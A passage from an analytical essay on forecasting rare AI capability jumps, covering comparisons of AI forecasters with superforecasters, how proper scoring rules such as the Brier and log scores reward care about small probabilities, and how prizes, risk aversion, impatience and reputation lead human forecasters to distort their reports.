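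Ye and colleagues let their model search for its own evidence and had it forecast each event on several dates. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks and cut the Brier score by about 14% on two benchmarks. Repeated forecasts do little to make up for the shortage of rare events, though, because all the forecasts for one event share the same outcome.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trains a model on market prices to avoid the noise of single outcomes. The model can learn from a price of 10% immediately, without waiting for one in ten such events to happen. Levy's small model matched Polymarket's prices more closely than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But a model that learns to match prices will also learn the market's mistakes, and a sponsor may want an AI forecast because no good market exists.

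### How AI forecasters compare with skilled people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half, called market questions, come from forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that this would happen a few months later. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

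"Statistically indistinguishable" here means that the data can't rule out equal accuracy (p = 0.41 for Cassi). The comparison also relies on forecasts that the superforecasters made in July 2024. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts, which they had little chance to do in 2024. This objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work.

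Participants could also see a recent market price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of comparisons, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. A forecaster that matches the superforecasters on these questions may therefore be little more accurate than the market.

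FutureEval, a series of tournaments that Metaculus runs for AI forecasters, provides a more recent comparison with humans. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters with strong records on Metaculus answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of ten bots, which it chose by their results on the questions that only bots answered.

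The bots scored an average of 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above. A year earlier, they had scored 20 points below. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, while a 1.25-point gap means about 1% lower. Individually, the professionals still looked stronger, since nine of the ten beat every bot.

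The summer tournament was closer still. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the ten best bots lost to the professionals by 0.26 points, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Only four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so a sponsor would have done far better by picking the ten best than by combining them all. This supports selection, at least on questions like these.

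### Whether skill carries over to novel events

Selecting forecasters requires a track record on similar questions, which doesn't exist for novel events. Typical questions in the spring FutureEval were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, but these were mostly questions that the market had nearly settled. Doing well on them doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a 1% chance of a capability jump from a 10% chance.

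Some habits that help on ordinary questions could even do harm on questions about rare events. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for a tournament but fails for a capability jump. de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI's great advantage is that it can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis. This advantage is probably smaller for an event without an agreed base rate.

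Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows how hard it is to know when to trust AI forecasts. Its author asked two AI forecasters whether the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. The author, whose allies are working for such a treaty, decided that this was probably not the kind of question these systems are good at. That may be right, or it may be an excuse for ignoring an unwelcome answer, and the systems have no record on comparable questions that would settle it.

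The evidence on human forecasters is not much more reassuring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters, whose earlier success was mostly in geopolitics, were about as accurate overall as subject experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Accuracy on those questions did not predict participants' views on long-run risk. Xu (2026) notes in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that one AI model trained on tens of thousands of news questions has not yet been tested in an expert tournament or in trading with real money.

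Supporters of selection can reply that a sponsor has to listen to somebody, and that people who reason well and change their minds readily are a better choice than people chosen at random. That seems right, but it justifies only a mild preference for forecasters with good records, and it gives much less reason to trust their exact numbers.

AI forecasters allow a test that would be hard to run on people, who can't forget what has already happened. As Levy explains, a developer can ask a model about events that occurred after its training data end, as long as the model has no access to later information. A sponsor could collect questions about past technological surprises and about many similar advances that people expected but that never came. It could then check whether the models that do best on ordinary questions also give higher probabilities to the surprises than to the other advances.

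## Whether a scoring rule can reward care about small probabilities

Automated market makers, prediction polls and the hiring of skilled forecasters all depend on proper scoring rules. Under such a rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe, but a careful estimate of a small probability may earn hardly more than a careless guess. If an event has a 1% chance, someone who spends a week working that out may earn almost exactly as much as someone who says 3% without thinking.

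### What a careless answer costs

Suppose the true probability is p and a forecaster reports q. Under the Brier score, the error costs her (p − q)² on average. Under the log score, an honest forecaster expects p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), while one who reports q expects p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The error therefore costs

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

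| True probability | Forecast | Average cost, Brier score | Average cost, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.087 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.0004 | 0.0092 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.000004 | 0.0009 |

Under the Brier score, forecasting 70% when the true probability is 50% adds 100 times as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 3% when the true probability is 1%. Under the log score, it adds about 9.5 times as much. But a sponsor who spends on precautions in proportion to the forecast risk would spend three times the right amount because of the 3% forecast, and only 1.4 times the right amount because of the 70% one.

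The log score does better than the Brier score because its penalty depends on the probability as well as the size of the error. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected penalty for a small error is roughly (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)), which is twice the squared error at 50% and about 50 times the squared error at 1%. When p is small, however, the penalty for a threefold overestimate is about 0.9p, so it still shrinks in proportion to the probability. A sponsor who paid $1,000 per point of log score would be offering about $9 for knowing that a chance is 1% and not 3%, and 90 cents for knowing that it is 0.1% and not 0.3%. At $1,000 per point of Brier score, the same improvements would earn 40 cents and less than a cent.

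An average score can also hide skill at forecasting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a contest with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare-event question perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips, and her average Brier score is 0.125. Another states the base rate for the rare events but lowers his Brier score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, so he wins with an average of about 0.10. Under the log score they would nearly tie, because perfect foresight improves her score by 0.199 per rare-event question, and he gains about 0.216 per coin flip if he always says either 82% or 18%.

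Judging forecasts of small probabilities by calibration alone can favour the less useful forecast. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her forecast is much more useful, but she looks badly calibrated. She does better under the log score, with a total of −3.2 over the 100 questions against −5.6 for the first forecaster.

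### Telling 1% from 3%

Small differences might still add up over many questions. Suppose one forecaster always says 1%, another always says 3%, and an observer starts out thinking each is equally likely to be right. Each No multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% forecaster by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, and each Yes divides them by three. If 1% is correct, the natural logarithm of the odds grows by an average of 0.0092 per question, which equals the expected loss in score in the table above. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so it takes about 325 independent questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the forecasts were 50% and 70%, and 50% were correct, it would take about 34.

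Progress toward 20 to 1 is also uneven. Getting 147 Nos in a row would be enough, and this has a 23% chance of happening if the true probability is 1%. But a single Yes cancels the effect of about 54 Nos. For 0.1% against 0.3%, the average number of questions needed rises to about 3,300.

No scoring rule can distinguish two forecasts more reliably than the log score, which already uses all the evidence in the outcomes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, cite the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which shows that among all tests with a given rate of false alarms, the one most likely to pick out the right forecast uses the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasts gave to the actual outcomes. The difference between the two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of that ratio.

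Nobody has 325 independent questions about capability jumps. Questions about the same few companies in the same year tend to resolve the same way, so a hundred of them may provide little more information than ten.

Mistaken resolutions further weaken the incentive to distinguish between small probabilities. Suppose 1% of questions resolve wrongly, whether the true answer is Yes or No. An event with a 0.1% chance will then resolve Yes about 1.1% of the time, and one with a 1% chance about 2% of the time. The tenfold difference in risk shrinks to about twofold in the resolutions, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting 1.1% for the rarer event. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for one system that wrote and resolved questions automatically.

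### Paying for research

If scores can't identify careful forecasters quickly, a sponsor can still try to make care worth the effort. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) compares how well proper scoring rules do this. In its model, the forecaster predicts tomorrow's toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. She can toss the coin as often as she likes today, for a small fee c per toss.

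Let R(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the probability is p, and R″(p) its second derivative, which measures how sharply R curves. After n tosses, one more raises her expected score by about p(1 − p)R″(p)/(2n²). She stops when that falls to c, so the number of tosses is roughly

n = √(p(1 − p)R″(p)/(2c)).

Under the Brier score, R″ is constant, so she does less research the closer p is to zero. Under the log score, R″ is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which cancels the other factor, so she does the same amount of research at every probability. Neyman and colleagues also consider a rule with a penalty of √((1 − x)/x), where x is the probability she gave to what happened. This rule encourages extra research when p is near zero. The table gives the number of tosses as a multiple of the number at 50%.

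| True probability | Brier score | Log score | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 1 | 4.0 |

This is a strong argument for the log score over the Brier score when events are rare. The paper's overall ranking doesn't reflect it, because the ranking treats every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely and so gives little weight to those near zero. In that ranking, the average error is only about 10% above the best possible under the Brier score and 3% above it under the log score.

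A forecaster also learns less about a rare event from the same amount of research. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the typical error in the estimated chance of heads is five percentage points, a tenth of the true value. For a coin that lands heads 1% of the time, the typical error is one percentage point, as large as the probability itself. The model assumes that evidence is cheap and plentiful, but forecasters of capability jumps have no comparable source of repeated trials. Its formula also holds only when the fee is tiny and p isn't extremely close to zero.

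The square-root rule is also hard to use in practice, because its penalties are so large that few forecasters would agree to them and few sponsors could collect them. A forecaster who gives a 1% probability to an event that then happens loses 9.9 points, and one who gives 0.1% loses 31.6.

If the sponsor never fines forecasters, the event's low probability limits how much they can gain from research. Suppose an event has a 2% chance on public information, and the sponsor pays between nothing and $1,000 depending on the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who has done no research can submit the same forecast as someone who knows the event won't happen. In the 98% of cases where it doesn't, she earns as much as that person. Research can increase her pay only in the other 2%, by at most $1,000, so even perfect foresight adds no more than $20 to her expected pay. To make a $5,000 study worthwhile,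 the sponsor would have to offer a maximum payment of at least $250,000.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Hartline, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows that a simple bet is the rule that best rewards research on a single question. For example, a forecaster who starts with an estimate of 2% could choose between $1,000 if the event happens and $20.41 if it doesn't. The two options are worth the same to her at 2%, so she picks the first if research raises her estimate and the second if research lowers it. Suppose research has a 10% chance of raising her estimate to 11% and will otherwise lower it to 1%. The bet makes that research worth $9.18 to her. Paying her $1,000 minus $1,000 times her Brier score makes it worth 90 cents.

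But the sponsor learns only whether the forecaster's estimate is above or below 2%. A forecaster whose estimate is 3% makes the same choice as one whose estimate is 40%. The sponsor could offer bets at several odds, but would have to divide the $1,000 among them, so each bet would give the forecaster less reason to do the research.

### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

One possible remedy is to count rare events more heavily, or to score only those events. The public often judges forecasters this way. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it, without asking how many other crises they had predicted. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter because they had not warned the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The supreme court acquitted them three years later.

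Lerch and colleagues call the result the forecaster's dilemma and demonstrate it with a simulation in which forecasters predict a number that is partly knowable and partly random noise. The perfect forecaster knows the knowable part and reports it. The extremist also knows it but always adds 2.5. A third forecaster doesn't know it and always predicts the long-run average. The table gives their mean squared errors, where lower is better.

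| | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores far worse across all cases but wins easily if people look only at the extreme outcomes. Lerch and colleagues find that this problem is worst when events are hard to predict. If the quantity being forecast is mostly predictable, the perfect forecaster wins even on the extreme cases. Capability jumps are presumably closer to the hard-to-predict case.

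For a yes-or-no event, the effect on an honest forecaster is easy to calculate. If her score counts w times as much when the event happens, her best report under either the Brier or the log score is

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With a true probability of 1% and a weight of 10, the best report is 9.2%. As the weight grows, the best report approaches 100%. If the sponsor announced the weight in advance, they could convert 9.2% back into 1%. But nobody knows how large the weight is when it comes from journalists' attention or a court's anger.

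A sponsor can emphasise extremes and keep the scoring rule proper by weighting the question instead of the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a full probability distribution for next year's best score on a benchmark. The sponsor can take a Brier score for every possible threshold ("will it exceed 60?", "will it exceed 61?") and add them up to get the continuous ranked probability score. Giving more weight to the high thresholds keeps the rule proper, because every threshold counts whether or not the outcome passes it.

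In the simulation, this weighted score put the extremist back in last place, but it hardly distinguished the perfect forecaster from the one who knew nothing, with scores of 0.018 and 0.019. A weighted version of the log score separated them better, with scores of 0.164 and 0.204. Lerch and colleagues tested whether weighted scores were better at detecting a forecast with the wrong extremes, and found that the ordinary log score did about as well, as one would expect from the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

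### Why no score can check the far end of a forecast

In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that no proper score can detect certain mistakes about the tail of a distribution, the part that covers the most extreme outcomes.

Suppose G is the true distribution of the damage from AI accidents, and under G the damage can never exceed $10 billion. F is a distribution with no upper limit. A forecaster reports a mixture that takes a small share λ from F and the rest from G. However small λ is, the mixture has no upper limit either, so it is completely wrong about the worst case. Brehmer and Strokorb show that reporting the mixture instead of G costs at most

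λ/(1 − λ) × (the cost of reporting G if F were true).

When λ is one in a million, reporting the mixture instead of G lowers the expected score by a negligible amount. Because the scoring rule is proper, if outcomes followed the mixture, reporting it would score at least as well on average as reporting G. But those outcomes would come from G in all but a fraction λ of cases, so the mixture can't score much worse than G when they all come from G.

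Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that combining several scores doesn't help. They suggest instead checking whether outcomes pass a high threshold as often as forecast, and whether those that do exceed it by as much as forecast. A forecaster can pass one check and fail the other. They try this on European rainfall, where heavy rain is common enough to study. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), evaluating forecasts of rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

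The theorem is less damaging for AI forecasting than it may sound, because it concerns the shape of a distribution's tail, while most sponsors want to know the chance of passing a stated threshold, such as damage above $1 billion by 2035. Ordinary scoring rules can handle that question, but they reward a good answer very little.

### When honesty stops being the best policy

A proper rule makes honesty optimal only for someone who wants the highest expected score, and most people also dislike risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who earns $100 minus $100 times the Brier score. She believes a project has a 75% chance of success. If she says so, she gets $93.75 if it succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. If she says 50%, she gets $75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer that.

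The distortion is proportionally larger for rare events. In Liu and Saona's model of risk aversion, someone who would accept a sure $38 in place of a coin flip for $100 does best under this payment rule by reporting about 68% when she believes 75%, and about 2.5% when she believes 1%. The second report is more than double her actual belief, and thinking harder about the event would not correct it.

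Liu and Saona show that a sponsor who knows how risk-averse a forecaster is can adjust the payments so that honesty is optimal again. But they prove that a rule that is proper for every degree of risk aversion can reveal at most whether the forecaster thinks the event is more likely than not. Like the Bayesian truth serum, such a rule can't distinguish a forecaster who thinks a capability jump has a 1% chance from one who thinks it has a 10% chance.

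Experimenters often avoid the effects of risk aversion by rewarding forecasters with chances to win a fixed prize. A better score gives a higher chance of winning, so a forecaster who wants the prize should maximise that chance. For rare events the incentive is still tiny. Under the Brier version, reporting 3% when the true probability is 1% lowers the forecaster's chance of winning by 0.04 percentage points.

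This method also assumes that the prize is worth the same to the forecaster whatever happens, as *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes. That is doubtful for a large jump in AI capability, because an AI company's employee might become rich if it happened and care less about the prize. If the prize would be worth half as much to him in that case, w is 0.5 in the formula above, and he does best by reporting 0.5% when he believes the chance is 1%.

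The timing of rewards has the opposite effect. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a best-of-three contest in which Alice has won the first game against Bob. Alice can win the series in the second game, but Bob can win it only in the third, so a forecaster who prefers to collect her reward early gains by overstating Alice's chances. The same incentive applies to a question about whether a capability jump will happen before some deadline, because the question can resolve early only if the answer is Yes.

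Suppose the deadline is ten years away and the event, if it happens, is equally likely to happen at any time before then. For a forecaster who discounts future rewards by 10% a year, a payment made when the event happens is worth on average about 1.7 times as much as one made at the deadline. If she believes the chance is 1%, her best report is therefore about 1.7%.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in 2,005 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. They compared 775 questions with fixed dates, such as elections, with 798 that could resolve Yes early. Among 202 active forecasters, events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% on questions that could resolve early. The difference persisted when they compared forecasts by the same people and adjusted for topic. Events that happen 30% of the time got an average forecast of 32.9% if their dates were fixed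 and 36.4% if they could happen early.

The pattern is clear, but impatience may not be the main cause. For impatience to explain that last difference, forecasters would have to value an early reward about 17% more than a later one, although the median forecast had only 118 days to run. That would be extraordinary impatience, especially for reputation points. Forecasters may instead expect change to come sooner than it does. Hoga and Lehmann reply that on a small set of questions asking whether something would not happen, forecasts were too low instead of too high. But someone who expects change too soon would make that mistake too. The fitted lines show no inflation for forecasts below about 7%, so the data don't confirm the effect for improbable events.

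Whatever the cause, a sponsor can remove the incentive by paying everyone on the same fixed date, which Hoga and Lehmann consider the best option in most cases. However, someone who correctly predicts a jump in the first year may then wait another nine years to be paid. The alternatives are to correct the forecasts afterwards, offer no reward, or increase later payments, which requires knowing each forecaster's discount rate.

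Forecasters also have to understand the rule. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested the method that pays in chances to win a prize. They told people the objective probability of an event and asked them to report it, so anyone could answer correctly by repeating the number. When they explained the incentives in full, more than 40% of the reports were wrong, mostly in the direction of 50%. People were more truthful when they weren't given the numerical details of the incentives. For a rare event, an error towards 50% is an overestimate and can easily be large.

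### Whether people can tell small probabilities apart

All this matters more if people have precise beliefs about small probabilities for a rule to draw out, and there is some evidence that skilled forecasters do. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues rounded more than 800,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to a few broad categories, like those in the verbal scales that intelligence analysts use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and precision helped most near the ends of the scale. These forecasters could evidently tell 2% from 10%. But they were forecasting geopolitical events a few months away, and the study provides little evidence about whether forecasters can tell 0.1% from 1%.

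The Metaculus data are less encouraging. Even on fixed-date questions, the straight line that Hoga and Lehmann fitted implies that events given a 5% chance almost never happened. A line fitted to the whole range of probabilities is unreliable at the low end, but Hoga and Lehmann also suspect that forecasts of improbable events are generally too high.

Members of the public don't seem to have stable estimates of very small risks. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the risk of human extinction, those who answered in odds ("1 in X"), with examples of other unlikely events for comparison, gave estimates orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages. People who answer in percentages may regard 1% as about the smallest number worth writing down.

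A scoring rule would do little to correct such answers. Suppose the true chance of an event is one in a million and someone says 1%. This ten-thousandfold error raises the expected penalty by only 0.0001 under the Brier score and 0.010 under the log score. The log score penalizes it about as much as saying 3% when the truth is 1%. The opposite mistake, saying one in a million when the truth is 1%, also adds 0.0001 under the Brier score, but 0.082 under the log score. A sponsor who mainly fears that forecasters will dismiss a real risk therefore has a good reason to use the log score.

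## Whether prizes and reputations distort what forecasters say

Even under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster may have a reason to report a number she doesn't believe. Risk aversion and impatience can give her one, and so can wanting to win a contest or, if she is a professional expert, wanting others to think well of her.

### When only the best score wins

Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that an AI system has a 5% chance of passing some test this year, and a sponsor gives a single prize for the best Brier score, breaking ties by lot. If everyone honestly reports 5%, each forecaster has a 1% chance of winning. If one of them reports 50% instead, she beats the other 99 whenever the system passes, so her chance of winning is 5%. If she reports 0%, she wins whenever the system fails, so her chance is 95%. Reporting 0% gives her a slightly worse expected Brier score than reporting 5% (0.05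 against 0.0475), but the prize doesn't depend on the expected score.

Other people will notice this and move to 0% too. Once 99 people say 0%, the last one can win 5% of the time by giving any higher number. The contest settles when 95 people say 0% and five say 100%. Each then has a 1% chance of winning again, nobody gains by switching, and anyone who honestly says 5% is certain to lose. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, if enough contestants share the same belief, they all report 0% or 100%, in proportions that approach the true probabilities as the contest grows.

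A sponsor could still recover the right answer here by averaging the 100 reports, but this works only in a large contest. If fewer than 20 people enter and all of them say 0%, each has a better than 5% chance of winning the tie, so nobody gains by reporting anything else. For an event with a 1% chance, the contest would need more than 100 entrants. A small contest on a rare event may therefore produce a unanimous 0%, whether the true chance is 4% or one in a million.

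Competing forecasters can be tempted to exaggerate even when their beliefs differ, as they usually do. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied two forecasters who care partly about their scores and partly about beating each other. They found that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two people who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a number above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

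Some contestants choose their forecasts to improve their chances of a high finish. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on the data-science competition site Kaggle. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a reader who knows how forecasters are exaggerating can correct for it, but a reader who takes the reports at face value will think even well-calibrated forecasters are overconfident.

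### Whether more questions make people honest

Forecasters can improve their chance of placing near the top of a short contest by distorting their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question contest among 31 people, one of whom knew the true distribution of every quantity. When she reported it honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much above the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting two of her five forecasts raised this to 17.3%. She gained much less by distorting a forecast in contests with more than about ten questions, where a lucky guess on one question counts for less.

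Honest forecasters were still at a disadvantage with ten questions in another of their simulations. Some skilled forecasters took the question where their forecast was closest to 50% and changed that forecast at random to 0% or 100%. This group reached the top five most often. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached it less often than any other group, including unskilled forecasters.

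MacKay calculates how long luck can hide a difference in skill. Suppose every event has a 50% chance and one forecaster always says 60%. His mistake costs him 0.01 per question on average, but luck typically moves his Brier score by 0.1 on a single question. Over 100 questions, the effect of luck on his average score shrinks to about 0.01, which leaves him a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, he still has a 2% chance. In general, if the true probability is p and the forecast is q, it takes about

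4p(1 − p)/(q − p)²

questions to get the chance down to 16%, and four times as many to get it down to 2%. For someone who says 2% when the truth is 1%, that means roughly 400 and 1,600 questions.

A leaderboard has to rank more than two people, which can be hard to do precisely. In the World Cup tournament that MacKay won, he could estimate the rank of each of the top 15 to 20 forecasters only to within about three to five places.

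Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that even a very long contest doesn't guarantee honesty. In their example, one forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If she says 90%, she wins as long as more than 70% of the events go the way she expects. If she says 70%, that threshold falls to 60%. She therefore has a better chance of winning if she moves her forecasts towards her rivals'.

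She has little incentive to misreport in this case, because she will almost certainly win anyway. With 32 questions, being honest would make her lose the prize in fewer than one in a thousand contests. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they can win and neither knows much about what the other will report. A contest between evenly matched forecasters may therefore work quite well.

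Hedging is more tempting for the leader in a close race. MacKay was leading his department's tournament with a few games to go, so he switched to more cautious forecasts than the ones he had calculated. These turned out nearly identical to the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been submitting all along. People just behind the leader have an incentive to make bolder forecasts. After the tournament switched to log scores, some players put all their probability on one result near the end, were wrong, and finished with a score of minus infinity.

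Collecting every forecast before the first event would stop people from adjusting their forecasts to the standings. But a sponsor who wants warning of a capability jump needs forecasters to keep updating.

### An audit of the platforms

Sempere and Lawsen also examined how three forecasting sites scored forecasts as of June 2021. They found that Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, which ran on the same software, didn't use a proper scoring rule.

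Good Judgment Open averaged each person's Brier score over the days a question was open. If the event happened early, the days up to that point counted as the whole question. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in exactly two weeks and otherwise won't happen, but the question stays open for a year. A forecast held for the first two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, and only 2/52 of it otherwise. A forecaster who believes 10% does best by reporting

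0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%

and dropping to 0% after the two weeks are up. The distortion gets worse on longer questions. If there is a 1% chance that something will happen on the first day of a two-year question, the best opening report is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but that doesn't follow from their own formula.) Questions about capability jumps are vulnerable to this flaw, which Metaculus avoided by also counting the days left after an early resolution.

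Sempere and Lawsen give one example of forecasters who may have responded to this incentive. On a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office before a certain date, the crowd's early forecasts were much too high. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters inflated them on purpose. The example is also weak evidence, since people may simply expect change to come too soon.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw, and that superforecasters worked on a separate platform with a proper scoring rule. It had raised the problem during the ACE tournaments, but other participants voted against fixing it. The flaw casts some doubt on the tournaments' findings about extremizing, because the flawed rule can reward it. For example, if an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards, a forecast of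 75% gets a better expected score than one of 60%. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the published findings was small. By Good Judgment's own figures, its project was at least 35% more accurate than any other team, so it would probably have won under a proper rule too.

They found another problem that matters for rare events. If a site ranks people by how much they beat the crowd on average, good forecasters should skip questions on which the crowd is already confident. Suppose the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen. Reporting 0% improves on the crowd's score by only a few thousandths of a point, while good forecasters typically beat it by 0.05 or more, so answering would lower her average.

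Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know. Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, and the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant. One of the site's top ten forecasters said they now commented less, especially when there was prize money, because sharing didn't benefit them. Five of the ten commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they answered. Nobody knows how often they would have commented without the competition, but one of the ten commented on 60%, so a forecaster can comment often and still rank highly.

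Metaculus has since replaced its old points with Peer scores. Its prize formula, which squares each person's total, is much better than a single prize but still rewards some gambling. Someone sure to score 10 points gets 100 shares of the pool, while someone with an even chance of 0 or 16 averages only 8 points but 128 shares. Forecasters also still have a reason for secrecy, because a Peer score falls when other people's forecasts improve.

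Long questions can also distort forecasts. A leading forecaster on CSET-Foretell, commenting on whether the US government would sue a big technology company, wrote that a Yes would bring a lot of points, but a No could come only years later, when they probably wouldn't care about their score. A ten-year question about a capability jump gives people even more reason to think this way.

### Experts with a reputation to protect

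Career worries can push forecasts towards the common view. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a forecaster whose clients judge her talent by comparing her forecast with what happens.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and an economist's own research points to 4%. She trusts both figures equally, so her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who assume she is honest would infer from that forecast that her research pointed to 4%. But she expects growth to be 3%, so she will look most talented if they think her research pointed to 3%. To give that impression, she has to forecast 2.5%.

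Clients who understand that a forecaster leans towards the common view will stop taking her forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that she then cannot convey everything she knows. Her forecasts become less precise, although they no longer lean towards that view.

A winner-takes-all contest has the opposite effect in the same model. If growth is far from 2%, few rivals will have come close, so a bold forecaster is more likely to win. With many contestants, everyone gives too much weight to their own research, and the economist in the example would forecast more than 3%. Two empirical studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite found that high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, which suggests that professional forecasters exaggerate more than they herd.

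Concern for reputation may discourage honest forecasts of rare events. Suppose an expert has private evidence that an event will happen, and such evidence points the right way 80% of the time. If the event started at even odds, she should now put its chance at 80%, and predicting it will probably make her look good. If it started at 5%, the same evidence raises its chance only to 17%. Someone who remembers only whether she predicted the event would then think her wrong about five times in six. Her reputation is safer if she keeps quiet, even though the risk has more than tripled. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test of reputational incentives by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, meaning closer to even odds. That result implies that experts would be least truthful about events such as a capability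 jump that nearly everyone thinks improbable.

A public record of exact probabilities would help a forecaster say what she believes, because she could say 17% and let people judge her over many such forecasts. But the record protects her only once it is long. An established expert probably has more to lose from a false alarm than an unknown one, who might gamble on being the only person to predict a technological jump.

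### People who call a big surprise correctly

When a surprise happens, the people who predicted it become famous. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. The forecasts covered three years of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The experts who had a big success by going against the prevailing view were the worst forecasters over the long term.

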